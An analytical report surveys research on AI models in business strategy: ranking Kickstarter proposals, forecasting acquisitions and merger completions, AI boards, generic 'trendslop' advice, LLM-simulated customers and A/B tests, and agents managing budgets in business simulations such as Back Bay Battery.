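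A model's general reputation is a poor guide too. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models at the time, scored about 0.35 in the first round, below two of the three experts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma beat the largest in the first round and lost to it in the second. A company that wants to screen proposals with a model would have to test that model on the kind of proposals it receives, and test again whenever the supplier replaces the model. All the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models would probably score higher.

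The comparison was also a little unfair to the people. The researchers built each model's ranking from hundreds of paired comparisons, which gives a more stable result than ranking all the projects at once, as the experts had to. The managers also judged pairs, but none saw more than six projects, so their combined ranking mixes the tastes and standards of hundreds of people. Nobody could do what an investor normally does, such as phone the founder or look at the price. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have given an edge to models used to that kind of prose.

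None of this would account for so large a gap between the best models and the managers. But the tournament measured judgment from a short written description, and managers who have spent years in an industry may know things that would never appear in one.

### Picking winners

An investor doesn't need to rank all 30 projects correctly, because a few projects raised nearly all the money. Totals ranged from $10 to $481,926, and the most successful project took over a third of everything pledged. Csaszar and colleagues therefore measured how much each forecaster's five top-ranked projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

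The managers did very well on this measure. Their five favourites captured 85% of the available money, compared with 50% for the best expert, even though their overall ranking was barely distinguishable from chance. They had mostly confused mediocre projects with one another, which costs an investor nothing. The expert made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes cost more.

A capital allocation committee with £10 million and 30 proposals will fund about five, and the order of the rest doesn't matter. A vendor that advertises a high rank correlation may therefore be selling a system that is very good at ranking proposals the committee would reject anyway. But the top-five measure depends so heavily on two or three very successful projects that missing one can ruin a good forecaster's score.

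The researchers also looked for what they call a centaur effect, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. They averaged the best expert's ranking with Gemini's, and the result scored 0.67, below the 0.74 Gemini scored alone. Averaging the top three models didn't help either. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

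Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human final check makes a good forecast worse, but their test did not include such a check. They combined rankings by arithmetic after everyone had finished, so no expert saw Gemini's predictions or had the chance to correct a specific error. Averaging a good forecast with a worse one will often make it less accurate. The test does not cover a finance chief who accepts 28 of a model's 30 placements and overrules two because she knows that a supplier is about to fail. Whether people overrule so selectively in practice depends on how advice affects those who receive it.

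### Forecasting acquisitions

The evidence is weaker for acquisitions, which involve far more money than Kickstarter campaigns. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) tried to predict how the stock market would react when a company announced an acquisition. They measured the reaction by the buyer's abnormal return, the movement in its share price beyond what the overall market would explain.

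Their system was a random forest, an older kind of machine learning that averages the output of many decision trees. It used 286 facts about each deal, such as its size and how the buyer was paying. The researchers trained it on 10,590 acquisitions by American listed companies, starting in 1976, and tested it on the next 2,647, from 2012 to 2022. Its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in market reactions. Share prices are very hard to predict, though, and Qu and colleagues cite other work in which fund managers could profit from forecasts about as weak.

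The model correctly predicted whether the reaction would be positive or negative for 1,530 of the 2,647 test deals, or 57.8%. Always predicting a positive reaction would have been right for 1,525 deals, or 57.6%, so the model did better by five deals. Qu and colleagues instead compare the model's accuracy with a coin toss and with the 51.8% of earlier deals that had a positive reaction.

The AI's ratings were somewhat informative. Investors reacted well to about 60% of the deals it rated favourably, compared with half of the 683 it rated unfavourably. Had the companies skipped those 683 deals, they would have avoided a combined loss in market value of about $13.5 billion over the decade. They would also have missed 339 deals that investors liked, so the saving comes from the size of the losses rather than their number.

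Some of what the model learned is also simple enough that a board could apply it without AI. One of the model's three most important inputs was whether the target was listed on a stock exchange. Across the sample, buyers' shares fell by 0.8% on average when they bought a listed company and rose by 1.4% when they bought a private one.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* overstates this study's findings when it describes them as showing that machine learning can outperform human decision-makers. The $13.5 billion figure compares the model with managers' choices, but the managers weren't trying only to maximise the share price on the day of the announcement. A deal can please investors at first and still fail years later because the two companies can't agree on a computer system. Qu and colleagues also found that predicted investor reactions were better for managers' real deals than for random pairings of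 buyers and targets, so the managers were evidently choosing with some skill.

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) tested language models more strictly on a narrower question, whether a deal would go through once the companies had announced it. Professional investors bet on this question. The test covered 404 large deals in 42 countries, all announced between February and December 2025, after the models' training data ended.

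The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a deal a 90% chance of closing, the score is 0.1², or 0.01, if it closes and 0.9², or 0.81, if it collapses. About 84% of deals close, so a forecaster could score well by always predicting that they will. To prevent this, the main version of the score gives the failed deals as much total weight as the successful ones. Answering "50%" every time scores 0.25.

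Leading general-purpose models scored between 0.201 and 0.259, where lower is better. The worst model did slightly worse than always forecasting a 50% chance. Probabilities inferred from share prices scored 0.199. Jajal and colleagues' specialised system scored 0.151, the best of any method they tried. It used twelve research agents to read merger agreements, regulatory filings and shareholder lists, then passed their findings to a language model for a forecast.

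Training on hindsight made most of the difference. The researchers told the system how each of 1,244 earlier deals had ended and had it explain which evidence should have counted most at the time. They then trained the forecasting model on those explanations. Without the hindsight the score worsened by 0.032, and with half as many deals it worsened by 0.026. The developers now use the system to support their own analysts and portfolio managers, so they have an interest in its success, but they also risk their own money on its forecasts.

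A chief executive who asks a general chatbot whether regulators will block a merger is therefore getting a forecast much closer to the 0.201–0.259 range than to 0.151, at least from models of that generation. Few companies could copy the specialised system for their own strategic decisions, because it learned from more than a thousand finished cases of one kind, while most companies enter a new country or close a factory only a few times in a decade.

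### One AI board against six human ones

Forecasting is only part of what a board does with a proposal. It also has to discuss it and decide. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment that compared six boards made up of human executives with one made up of chatbots. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, a column for the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors, describes how it worked. All the boards had the same agenda and the same business problem, and each held a meeting that produced a transcript. The AI board was a set of agents that spoke to one another and shared a structured memory, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

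Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, depth of exploration and the performance of the chair. The AI board did better on almost all of them. On decision quality, assessors said the humans "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy", while the AI board reached clear resolutions with next steps and contingencies. The human directors had often not engaged much with the papers, whereas the AI directors quoted figures from them and resolved discrepancies as they went along.

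The AI's advantage in reading the papers is real, but Stern reports the assessors' comments rather than their scores, so it is hard to know how large the difference was or how often the human and AI assessors disagreed. There was also only one AI board, so we can't tell whether another run, with a different model or different instructions, would have done as well.

A bigger problem is that the experiment had no outcome to check the decisions against, whereas the money raised by the Kickstarter projects showed who had been right. Here, "decision quality" meant how good the decision looked to assessors, and language models are very good at producing text that looks decisive and well organised. Assessors reading a transcript could easily think a board was confused when it hesitated because the case didn't contain enough information to decide. AI assessors may also prefer the way other AI systems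 write.

The experts did notice that the AI board struggled with the informal, interpersonal and cultural side of governance. This matters because a real board has to get a decision past managers who can obstruct it. Shekshnia and Yakubovich see AI boards as a way to rehearse a discussion and find blind spots, and don't recommend replacing directors with them. Yakubovich told Stern that he can't foresee a time when AI will be sure to avoid major mistakes.

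### The same advice for everybody

An AI board can be organised and well informed and still give a company the same advice it would give any other. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Harvard Business Review, March 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested how much a model's advice depends on the company asking for it. They gave seven leading models seven choices between opposed strategic approaches. They ran more than 15,000 trials that varied the prompt and more than 15,000 that varied the company's context.

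The models nearly always chose the same fashionable strategies. The researchers call this "trendslop" and compare the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that models from different developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, gave near-identical recommendations whatever the industry. Asking a second model for its opinion is therefore less useful than it seems.

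Describing the company in more detail reduces the bias modestly, according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study. AI Marketing Insights' *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*, a trade newsletter, puts the shift in recommendations at about 11%.

The manufacturer with a kitchen unit and a garden unit shows why this is a problem. Suppose its kitchen knives have a loyal following among cooks, while its garden hoses are much like everyone else's and customers buy whichever is cheapest. The kitchen unit should probably compete on quality and the garden unit on cost. A model that recommends competing on quality to both will be right about the knives and may impress the kitchen unit's manager, but it hasn't used any of the information that distinguishes the two businesses.

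The researchers also warn about a "hybrid trap", in which the model recommends a mixture of the two strategies. Companies choose between strategies because doing both is often expensive or impossible. A factory set up to make the cheapest possible hose, for example, can't easily make a luxury one as well. A hybrid still sounds balanced, and a divided committee may welcome it. The Duisburg-Essen summary advises executives to treat a hybrid recommendation as a warning and to work out the risks and benefits of each option separately.

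Similar AI advice is a further problem for strategy in particular, because a company gains an advantage by doing something valuable that its rivals aren't doing. If all ten retailers in a market follow similar advice from the same few models, none of them gains an advantage from it, even if the advice is sensible.

The study doesn't show how much money a company would lose by following the models. Some strategies may be popular because they usually work, in which case a bias towards them would be right more often than wrong. The study also tested choices between broad approaches, whereas an executive who uploads the accounts, the customer data and last year's board papers gives the model far more information. The merger forecasts suggest that such context can help, because Jajal and colleagues' system did worse, by 0.021, when it had only the basic facts of each deal.

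### How a good forecaster can give generic advice

The results are consistent partly because a constant bias doesn't affect a ranking. If a model overrates every Kickstarter project by $20,000, its ranking of them doesn't change. But when a model chooses between two abstract strategies and the prompt contains little that favours either, its standing preference decides the answer. The tournament design removes much of this kind of bias, and the trendslop study was built to detect it.

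Knowing the average opinion is also more useful for predicting Kickstarter success than for choosing a strategy. A Kickstarter project succeeds if it appeals to thousands of ordinary backers, and a model trained on an enormous amount of ordinary people's writing ought to be good at guessing what they like. In strategy, the average opinion gives a company little advantage because its competitors already have it.

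Companies tend to let AI suggest the options and have people choose among them. In Fama and Jensen's terms, AI initiates and people ratify. The evidence, however, is strongest for a use that most companies haven't planned for, which is having AI compare proposals that people have written. The tournament suggests that, for some decisions, models are better at this than at coming up with the company's direction themselves. Ratification requires more than accuracy, so this doesn't mean a model should have the final say. But a committee that receives 200 funding requests could reasonably have a model compare them in pairs, showing it each pair in both orders, before anyone argues for their favourite.

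A company can also easily test for generic advice by describing its situation and asking for a recommendation, then reversing the facts that ought to matter and asking again. If the company changes the description to say that the garden unit's customers care only about quality, and the advice stays the same, the advice wasn't specific to that unit.

### Can a model trained on the past think of something new?

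Some strategy scholars think language models can't do the most important part of strategy, which they see as a more basic problem than bias. Teppo Felin argues that AI is inherently backward-looking because it recombines correlations from past data, mostly about populations rather than particular companies. A strategist has to reason about causes, imagine something that doesn't exist yet, and work out how to bring it about. On this view, more data doesn't help, because there are no data about a business that nobody has tried.

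McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models are superb at expressing what people have typically written on a subject, which makes them good at summaries and well-known frameworks but unable to produce breakthroughs. A model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and then choosing one. Phrases that were common in its training text get most of the probability, and the software that makes the choice usually picks from only the most likely candidates.

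Suppose, using invented numbers, that a retailer in 1962 could ask a model how to grow, and the model gave a 60% probability to opening in big cities, 35% to cutting prices and 1% to building large stores in small towns, which is what worked for Walmart. If the software kept only the options that make up the top 95%, it would never suggest small towns, however many times the retailer asked.

The example also shows where the argument is weak. A model generates a strategy word by word, and a rare idea can consist entirely of common words. The likelihood of each word also depends on the preceding text, so a prompt that describes cheap land, poor local shops and a truck route can make the small-town answer the most likely one. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that work, which can shift their output away from common answers. McBride's account explains trendslop well, but it doesn't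 establish that models can't avoid it.

AI has already made breakthroughs in science. Csaszar and colleagues mention systems that design proteins and discover physical laws, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Strategy may still be harder in one respect, because a company has to spend money to find out whether a strange strategy works and can afford to try very few. In mathematics, a system can try thousands of strange ideas and keep the one that works, since a proof can be checked before anyone relies on it.

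The tournament is evidence against the strongest version of Felin's argument. None of the projects existed when the models were trained, yet the models could predict a good deal about them from past patterns. The models' scores also correlated more closely with scores on a test of expert-level reasoning than with scores on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that the models were doing more than recalling facts, but the evidence is weak because there were only 19 models. Felin could reply that a new phone case or camera is a variation on something familiar. Csaszar and colleagues accept this, and say that their results concern evaluating ideas, not creating them, and that Kickstarter campaigns produce quick results and face no competitors who react.

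The tournament and both studies of acquisitions test prediction, the lowest level of the causal ladder of strategic tasks. Csaszar and colleagues cite some evidence from higher levels. In an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, language models beat people at picking the analogy with the right underlying structure when other analogies competed for attention. Picking the right analogy is part of level 3, where a company reasons from someone else's experience. In other work they cite, models did better than people in business simulations, though the designers had fixed the payoffs in advance.

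At level 4, where the strategist has to invent the model of how a business could work, the debate is still mostly theoretical. Human performance is not an obvious standard for AI here either. Felin's examples of great strategists are people whose theories turned out to be right, but many others had equally original theories and went bankrupt. In the tournament, one of three trained experts did about as well as random selection. To show that people are better at inventing strategies, researchers would need to count the failures too, and compare people's full record with the results of AI-devised strategies that companies funded.

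## When can an AI simulation of a market be trusted?

In the newest market simulations, language models play the customers. Researchers also build simulated markets to test AI agents. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compared the simulated customers with real people and found that the simulated customers can rank similar products quite well. They are much worse at copying a particular person and tend to exaggerate how strongly people react to a change. A price rise is one of the harder things to simulate, because the decision to raise prices depends on how strongly customers would react.

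### One number decides a price rise

Suppose a firm sells 1 million units a year at $100. Each unit costs $60, so the firm makes $40 million before fixed costs. It is considering a 5% price rise, which would increase its margin on each unit from $40 to $45.

The result depends on how many customers leave. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage of volume a firm loses for each 1% it adds to the price. If the elasticity is 1.2, the firm loses 6% of its volume, sells 940,000 units and makes $42.3 million. If it is 2.5, the firm loses 12.5%, sells 875,000 units and makes about $39.4 million. The price increase leaves profit unchanged if the firm loses 5/45 of its volume, or 11.1%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 2.2.

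A conventional scenario model is mostly arithmetic like this, in a spreadsheet with many more rows. An analyst changes a few inputs to produce the base, best and worst cases. Nobody on the committee will dispute the arithmetic, but the conclusion depends on the elasticity, which is an assumption. A more elaborate simulation helps only if it estimates the elasticity better.

Conventional estimates aren't very precise either. *Estimating Price Elasticity Matrices* (2026) fitted a demand model to weekly sales of 20 drinks at Chicago supermarkets in the 1990s, and its predictions had a median error of 34%. That is a large error when a loss of 11% decides the question, although a model can misjudge the level of sales and still get the change right. AI simulations therefore don't have to be especially accurate to be worth using.

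### From coded rules to simulated customers

An agent-based model replaces the single elasticity with a simulated population of customers and rivals. A programmer writes a rule for each type of customer, such as "switch if the rival is more than $8 cheaper", and one for each rival, such as "match any price rise after a month". The computer then runs the market month by month and adds up the sales. This can reveal effects that the spreadsheet misses, such as customers who leave before the rival matches the price rise and never come back. A sceptical director can also read the rules and object to them. But the rules take a long time to write, and the simulated rivals can't do anything the programmer didn't think of.

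With language models, a company can describe each role in plain English instead of writing rules for it. Fortune's *Strategizing with AI*, a column written mostly by BCG staff, describes a BCG platform on which models play customers, competitors and regulators with their own agendas. This is faster and can produce unexpected results, but nobody can read the rule that made a simulated customer leave.

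Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, built a simulator from H&M's online sales of 100 kinds of trousers. It works in four steps:

1. **Personas.** They grouped real customers by age, how often they bought, what they usually paid and what they mostly bought, and kept the 50 largest groups.
2. **Questions.** They gave GPT-5 mini a persona, a description and photo of the trousers, and a list of prices. It returned the probability that this customer would buy at each price. For one pair of jeans, a frequent buyer aged 25 to 34 had a 95% chance of buying at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99.
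3. **Calibration.** Those probabilities are far too high for people who merely see a product online. Huang and Wang therefore added a group that never buys, and adjusted the size of every group until the totals fitted H&M's sales.
4. **Simulation.** The simulator then produced a range of likely daily sales at each price. A company can use this to choose the price with the highest expected revenue, or one that does less badly in the worst quarter of outcomes.

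The simulated sales total depends heavily on calibration. Suppose 200 people see the jeans. Of these, 97% never buy, 2% have a 90% chance of buying and 1% have a 60% chance. The average chance is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.6, or 2.4%, so the shop sells about five pairs. The 90% and the 60% came from the language model, but the 97% came from sales data and has far more effect on the total.

Huang and Wang also corrected the model's probabilities directly. If the model gives a probability q, the corrected log-odds are a + b × log(q / (1 − q)), where a raises or lowers all the probabilities and b stretches or compresses the differences between them. Because b is positive, the correction changes the probabilities but keeps them in the same order.

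Huang and Wang fitted the simulator on 60 products and tested it on the other 40. Its average error was 1.38 sales per product per day, compared with 1.44 for a conventional statistical model that used the same descriptions and photos. Without the correction, the simulator's error was also 1.44. The gain is modest, and it was measured at prices H&M had actually charged. To test the simulator's pricing advice, they had to use a version of the simulator as the "true" market, so that test can't show whether the recommended prices would earn H&M more money.

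### What repeated runs can and can't fix

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so companies run these simulations repeatedly and average the results. Averaging reduces random variation but not bias. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model chose between brands of nappies 1,000 times at each price. Pampers' market share mostly fell as its price rose, but it rose slightly at $35 and $40. A company that compared the wrong two prices would have concluded that raising the price attracts customers, and would have been more confident in that conclusion because of the number of runs.

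Recommendations that recur across runs can also mislead executives, who usually see only a summary. BCG's platform looks for such recommendations. For one life insurer, it produced three that workshops with people had also produced, and two new ones, including more training in emotional intelligence and AI literacy. Fortune treats the overlap as grounds for confidence, though it accepts that frequency isn't probability. But a recommendation may recur because the models are biased towards fashionable advice.

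A summary of the price rise that said only "profit increases to $42.3 million" would be similarly unhelpful. Executives need to see the break-even elasticity of 2.2, how much of the simulated range is on each side of it, and how the simulator did in its last test on real customers.

### When simulated customers prefer higher prices

The closest test of the price-rise question is Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025). They surveyed about 1,000 Americans on whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to double the usual price. The people were less likely to buy as the price rose. But when GPT-4o mini answered the same questions, demand first rose with the price and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded.

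Changing the price in the prompt also changed the model's other assumptions. When the price was higher, the model assumed that competing products cost more, that the customer had paid more last time, and that the product would expire later. Those are sensible guesses about ordinary shopping, where high prices often go together. But a firm considering a price rise wants to know what happens if only its own price changes.

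Trying to fix a simulation by adding detail to the prompt can make it less accurate. When Gui and Toubia specified the competing product's price, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competing price. In another test, as the researchers expanded each customer's description from 14 facts to 30, the errors first shrank and then grew again.

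Telling the model about the experiment, including that the prices were random and that each customer saw only one, helped more, reducing the average error in the probability of buying from 0.53 to 0.40. Both errors are very large, since always answering "50%" can't be off by more than 0.50. Telling the model about the experiment and also training it on people's answers about other types of product reduced the error to 0.11.

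Even an error of 0.11 may be too large for the firm with the $100 product. If half its potential customers buy now, raising the price to $105 breaks even when that share falls to about 44%, a drop of less than six percentage points. The errors at $100 and $105 might cancel out, but the firm would have to check that they do. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and current ones may do better.

A simulator should at least predict whether a price change will raise or lower sales. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) tests whether simulated shoppers buy less when prices rise, and whether price-conscious shoppers react more. But volume falls whether the elasticity is 1.2 or 2.5, so a simulator could pass this test, get the size of the drop wrong, and still lead the firm to the wrong decision. *MALLES* (2026) takes a more promising approach by training language models on real sales records so that they learn how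 sensitive customers are to price.

### Matching a market without matching a person

Synthetic customers do better when a company wants to compare similar products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. For each person, the researchers, who included Colgate-Palmolive staff, asked GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to play a customer with the same age, income and other characteristics, and showed it the same product.

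When researchers asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. So the researchers let the models answer in a sentence. A second program converted the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to five reference sentences, one for each rating. "I'd probably buy it" might count partly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

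The synthetic customers' ratings then reached about 90% of the highest correlation with real ratings that could be expected. The researchers set that benchmark by splitting the real respondents in half and checking how well the two halves agreed about which products were more appealing. If the halves had a correlation of 0.70, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the synthetic and real ratings had a correlation of 0.63, not that the synthetic customers were right 90% of the time.

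Maier and colleagues also ran Gemini without any personal details. The overall spread of ratings became more realistic, but the score for telling products apart fell from 92% to 50%. A company that checked only whether the simulated ratings looked like real ones would have picked the worse simulator.

The figure is likely to be below 90% elsewhere because the researchers tuned the reference sentences on the same 57 surveys, and the models had probably been trained on a lot of text about toothpaste. The surveys also measured what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they actually buy.

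A digital twin is a more ambitious kind of simulation that models one real person using their previous answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that one set of twins was 72% accurate, or 88% after adjusting for people's own inconsistency when they answer the same question twice.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins of 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy was measured as 1 minus the average gap between person and twin, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83.

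| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is much less impressive given that random answers score 63%. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy, but they did help the model rank people by how high their answers would be. That is useful for finding likely buyers, though a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, which the researchers used for the main results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error because their answers were close to typical ones.

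The twins weren't very good at predicting averages either. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real one, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't fix this, because they share the same bias. Their answers also varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a real market, some customers leave at $101 and others would stay at $150, but if simulated customers are too alike, too many will leave at the same price.

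### Predicting a reaction to something new

Companies mostly want to simulate things they haven't tried, and twins seem to perform worse there. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that the model was reproducing the published result. On questions with a correct answer, twins also tended to answer correctly when people didn't. Simulated customers may therefore react badly to fees that most real customers would never notice.

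The most relevant evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of customers and compares what they do. Researchers at Shopify and Amazon checked whether AI agents simulating customers could predict the results of past tests. In *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), agents browsed real online shops before and after a redesign. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) and *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), agents saw different marketing designs.

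| Study | Real tests | What customers did | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Shopify | 50 | Added a product to the basket | 77% |
| Benomar and colleagues, Amazon | 20 | Clicked | 75% |
| Benomar and colleagues, Amazon | 20 | Subscribed | 80% |
| Hut and Masoero, Amazon | 67 | Clicked | 70% |

These figures look similar, but Hut and Masoero explain why theirs means little. Always predicting a win for the new version would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were so small that two runs of the same Amazon test would have agreed on the direction only about 69% of the time. That leaves little room for a simulator to show any skill.

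The other two studies used clearer cases. Benomar and colleagues excluded tests with ambiguous results, and Li and colleagues chose shops with plenty of traffic and substantial redesigns. In both studies, accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up. In the Amazon click tests, it rose from 40% to 75% when agents rated the two versions side by side instead of one at a time. At Shopify, it fell from 77% to 44% when the agents had a shopping goal but no profile of the buyer's habits and values.

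The size of the effect was harder to predict. Hut and Masoero's simulated customers overreacted, and the average error was several times larger than the typical real effect. The researchers then compared simulated behaviour with what the same customers had done before each test, and used the difference to correct the forecasts. In 16 tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold. But since most of the real effects were tiny, shrinking every forecast towards zero would also have helped a lot, so the improvement doesn't show that the simulator can distinguish good banners from bad ones.

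Overreaction could easily reverse the decision about the price rise. If the true elasticity is 1.2 and the simulated customers react twice as strongly as real ones, the simulated elasticity will be 2.4. The firm would then abandon a price rise worth $2.3 million a year.

### The case for simulating anyway

Li and colleagues ran 600 simulated shoppers through each shop in about five minutes, while a real test takes weeks and may show thousands of people a worse page. A company with 20 ideas can't test them all on real customers, so even a mediocre simulation could help it choose which to try first. Hut and Masoero warn that screening ideas this way may eliminate some that would benefit customers the model represents poorly. A company can guard against this by testing a few of the rejected ideas on real customers.

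A simulation can also be useful when nobody trusts its numbers. A director might use it to look for ways a price rise could go wrong. In the simulation, a rival might keep its price at $100 and advertise the difference, or a regulator might ask why the price went up. The exercise can be worthwhile even if neither response is likely.

Suppose the firm concludes that its elasticity will be 1.2 if its main rival also raises prices and 2.5 if it doesn't. The price rise gains $2.3 million in the first case and loses about $0.6 million in the second, so on average it pays if the rival is more than about 21% likely to follow. The board can now discuss the rival, which the sales director may know well. The answer could change if the rival uses a pricing agent that has learned to keep prices high. The firm could also raise the price in two regions first and measure the elasticity directly.

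### Who sets the assumptions, and who checks them

A simulation gives its users a lot of freedom to get the answer they want. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two attitude questionnaires with 252 different set-ups. The set-ups differed in the model, its settings, the personal details and the way the questions were presented, all in ways a researcher could defend. The real correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26, but the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The real figure is uncertain too, with only 85 people, but that doesn't explain the range, because every set-up simulated the same people.

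Suppose the true elasticity is 2.5, and each reasonable set-up has a 20% chance of producing an estimate below 2.2. A manager who wants the price rise and tries ten independent set-ups has an 89% chance of getting at least one result that supports it. The manager may be acting honestly, because people naturally keep adjusting a simulation that seems wrong and stop when it seems right.

The manager proposing the price rise therefore shouldn't also control the assumptions. Finance could own the elasticity, the personas and the calibration data, and the manager's unit could argue for changes in writing. Directors should be able to rerun the model with their own assumptions, which keeps approving a proposal separate from making it. Reruns are harmless as long as the company keeps all of them and the board sees the full range of results.

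*The Future is Coded* (Esposito and De Cremer, 2025) recommends auditing a simulation's assumptions, data sources and known limitations, and recording which scenarios it generated and on what basis. The recommendation is for public planning, but a company needs much the same record. It should include the exact prompts and model version, because a supplier's update can change the result even if the company changes nothing.

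Cummins also advises deciding what counts as success before running the simulation, and testing it on data not used to choose the set-up. In his own data, the set-up that best matched one half of the people was off by 0.003 on that half and by 0.381 on the other.

Once the firm has raised the price, it can score the forecast. Huang and Wang use the continuous ranked probability score, which works for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. The score is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where y is the actual result, X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. A lower score is better. If a forecast gives equal chances to losing 6% and 12.5% of volume, it scores about 1.6 whichever happens. A forecast that names only one of them scores 0 if it is right and 6.5 if it is wrong, so false confidence leads to worse average scores over time.

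The score means little without a comparison, so the firm should also score a simple rule, such as assuming the same elasticity as last time. It should compare regions where the price went up with regions where it didn't, because sales change for other reasons too. If the firm only raises prices when the simulation predicts a profit, it will never learn which rejected price rises would have made money. It could find out by occasionally testing a rejected price rise in a small regional trial.

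## How well do AI agents manage a budget over time?

The best AI agents of 2026 can run a simulated company for more than a year and finish with a profit, but their results vary widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol turned $1 million into $11.3 million in one of three runs of a simulated software company and went bankrupt in the other two. A fixed rule with no language model did better than every agent in that test. An AI manager running a real shop in San Francisco was still losing money in September 2026, five months after the shop opened.

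Managing a budget takes a long series of decisions, and each one changes what the agent can do next. Money spent on stock in March isn't there for wages in April, and a research project may cost money for years before it earns any. Forecasting the effect of a price rise, by contrast, takes a single judgment that the company can score when the sales figures arrive. Researchers mostly study budget management in business simulations, where they can run the same company many times. The results depend heavily on how the simulation values the company on the final day of the run.

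### An old battery and a new one

In an early trial from February to July 2024, 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o ran simulated car companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that the AI did better on profit and market share but handled unpredictable shocks badly. One of the researchers had founded the firm that designed the simulation.

Results from a single model go out of date quickly, so *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that many business schools use. It compared their results with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts.

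The player runs a battery maker for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new type brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and good management can reduce the loss but not prevent it. The new battery needs several years of steady research before many customers want it, but its sales can then grow very fast. A player who spends too much on the new battery too early runs out of the profits that pay for the research.

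In the game, research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so an optimistic forecast allows a bigger research budget. A player who forecasts $300 million can spend $9 million on research, but if sales reach only $200 million, they are a third below forecast. The game fires a player whose sales are more than 20% below forecast for more than three years, or 50% below in any one year. It also fires anyone who loses money three years in a row.

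Solutions to the Back Bay Battery game are in teaching materials, which the models may have seen in training. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win the game, four gave detailed answers that matched those materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company "EnergyCo", gave the batteries invented names and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models could give useful advice when asked about EnergyCo.

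Models improved from GPT-3.5 until early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the student average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers tested in December 2025.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits on the old battery but earned very little from the new one. GPT-5 stopped research on the new battery because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". The game also fired some of the newer models early, but in an easier version without firing, GPT-5 still did well on profit and badly on the new battery.

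Models give different advice when they aren't managing the money. When the trendslop study had models choose between broad strategies, they tended to favour the long term over the short term. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts, but it suggests that a company can't predict how a model will divide a budget from the strategies it recommends.

### Was it a mistake to neglect the new battery?

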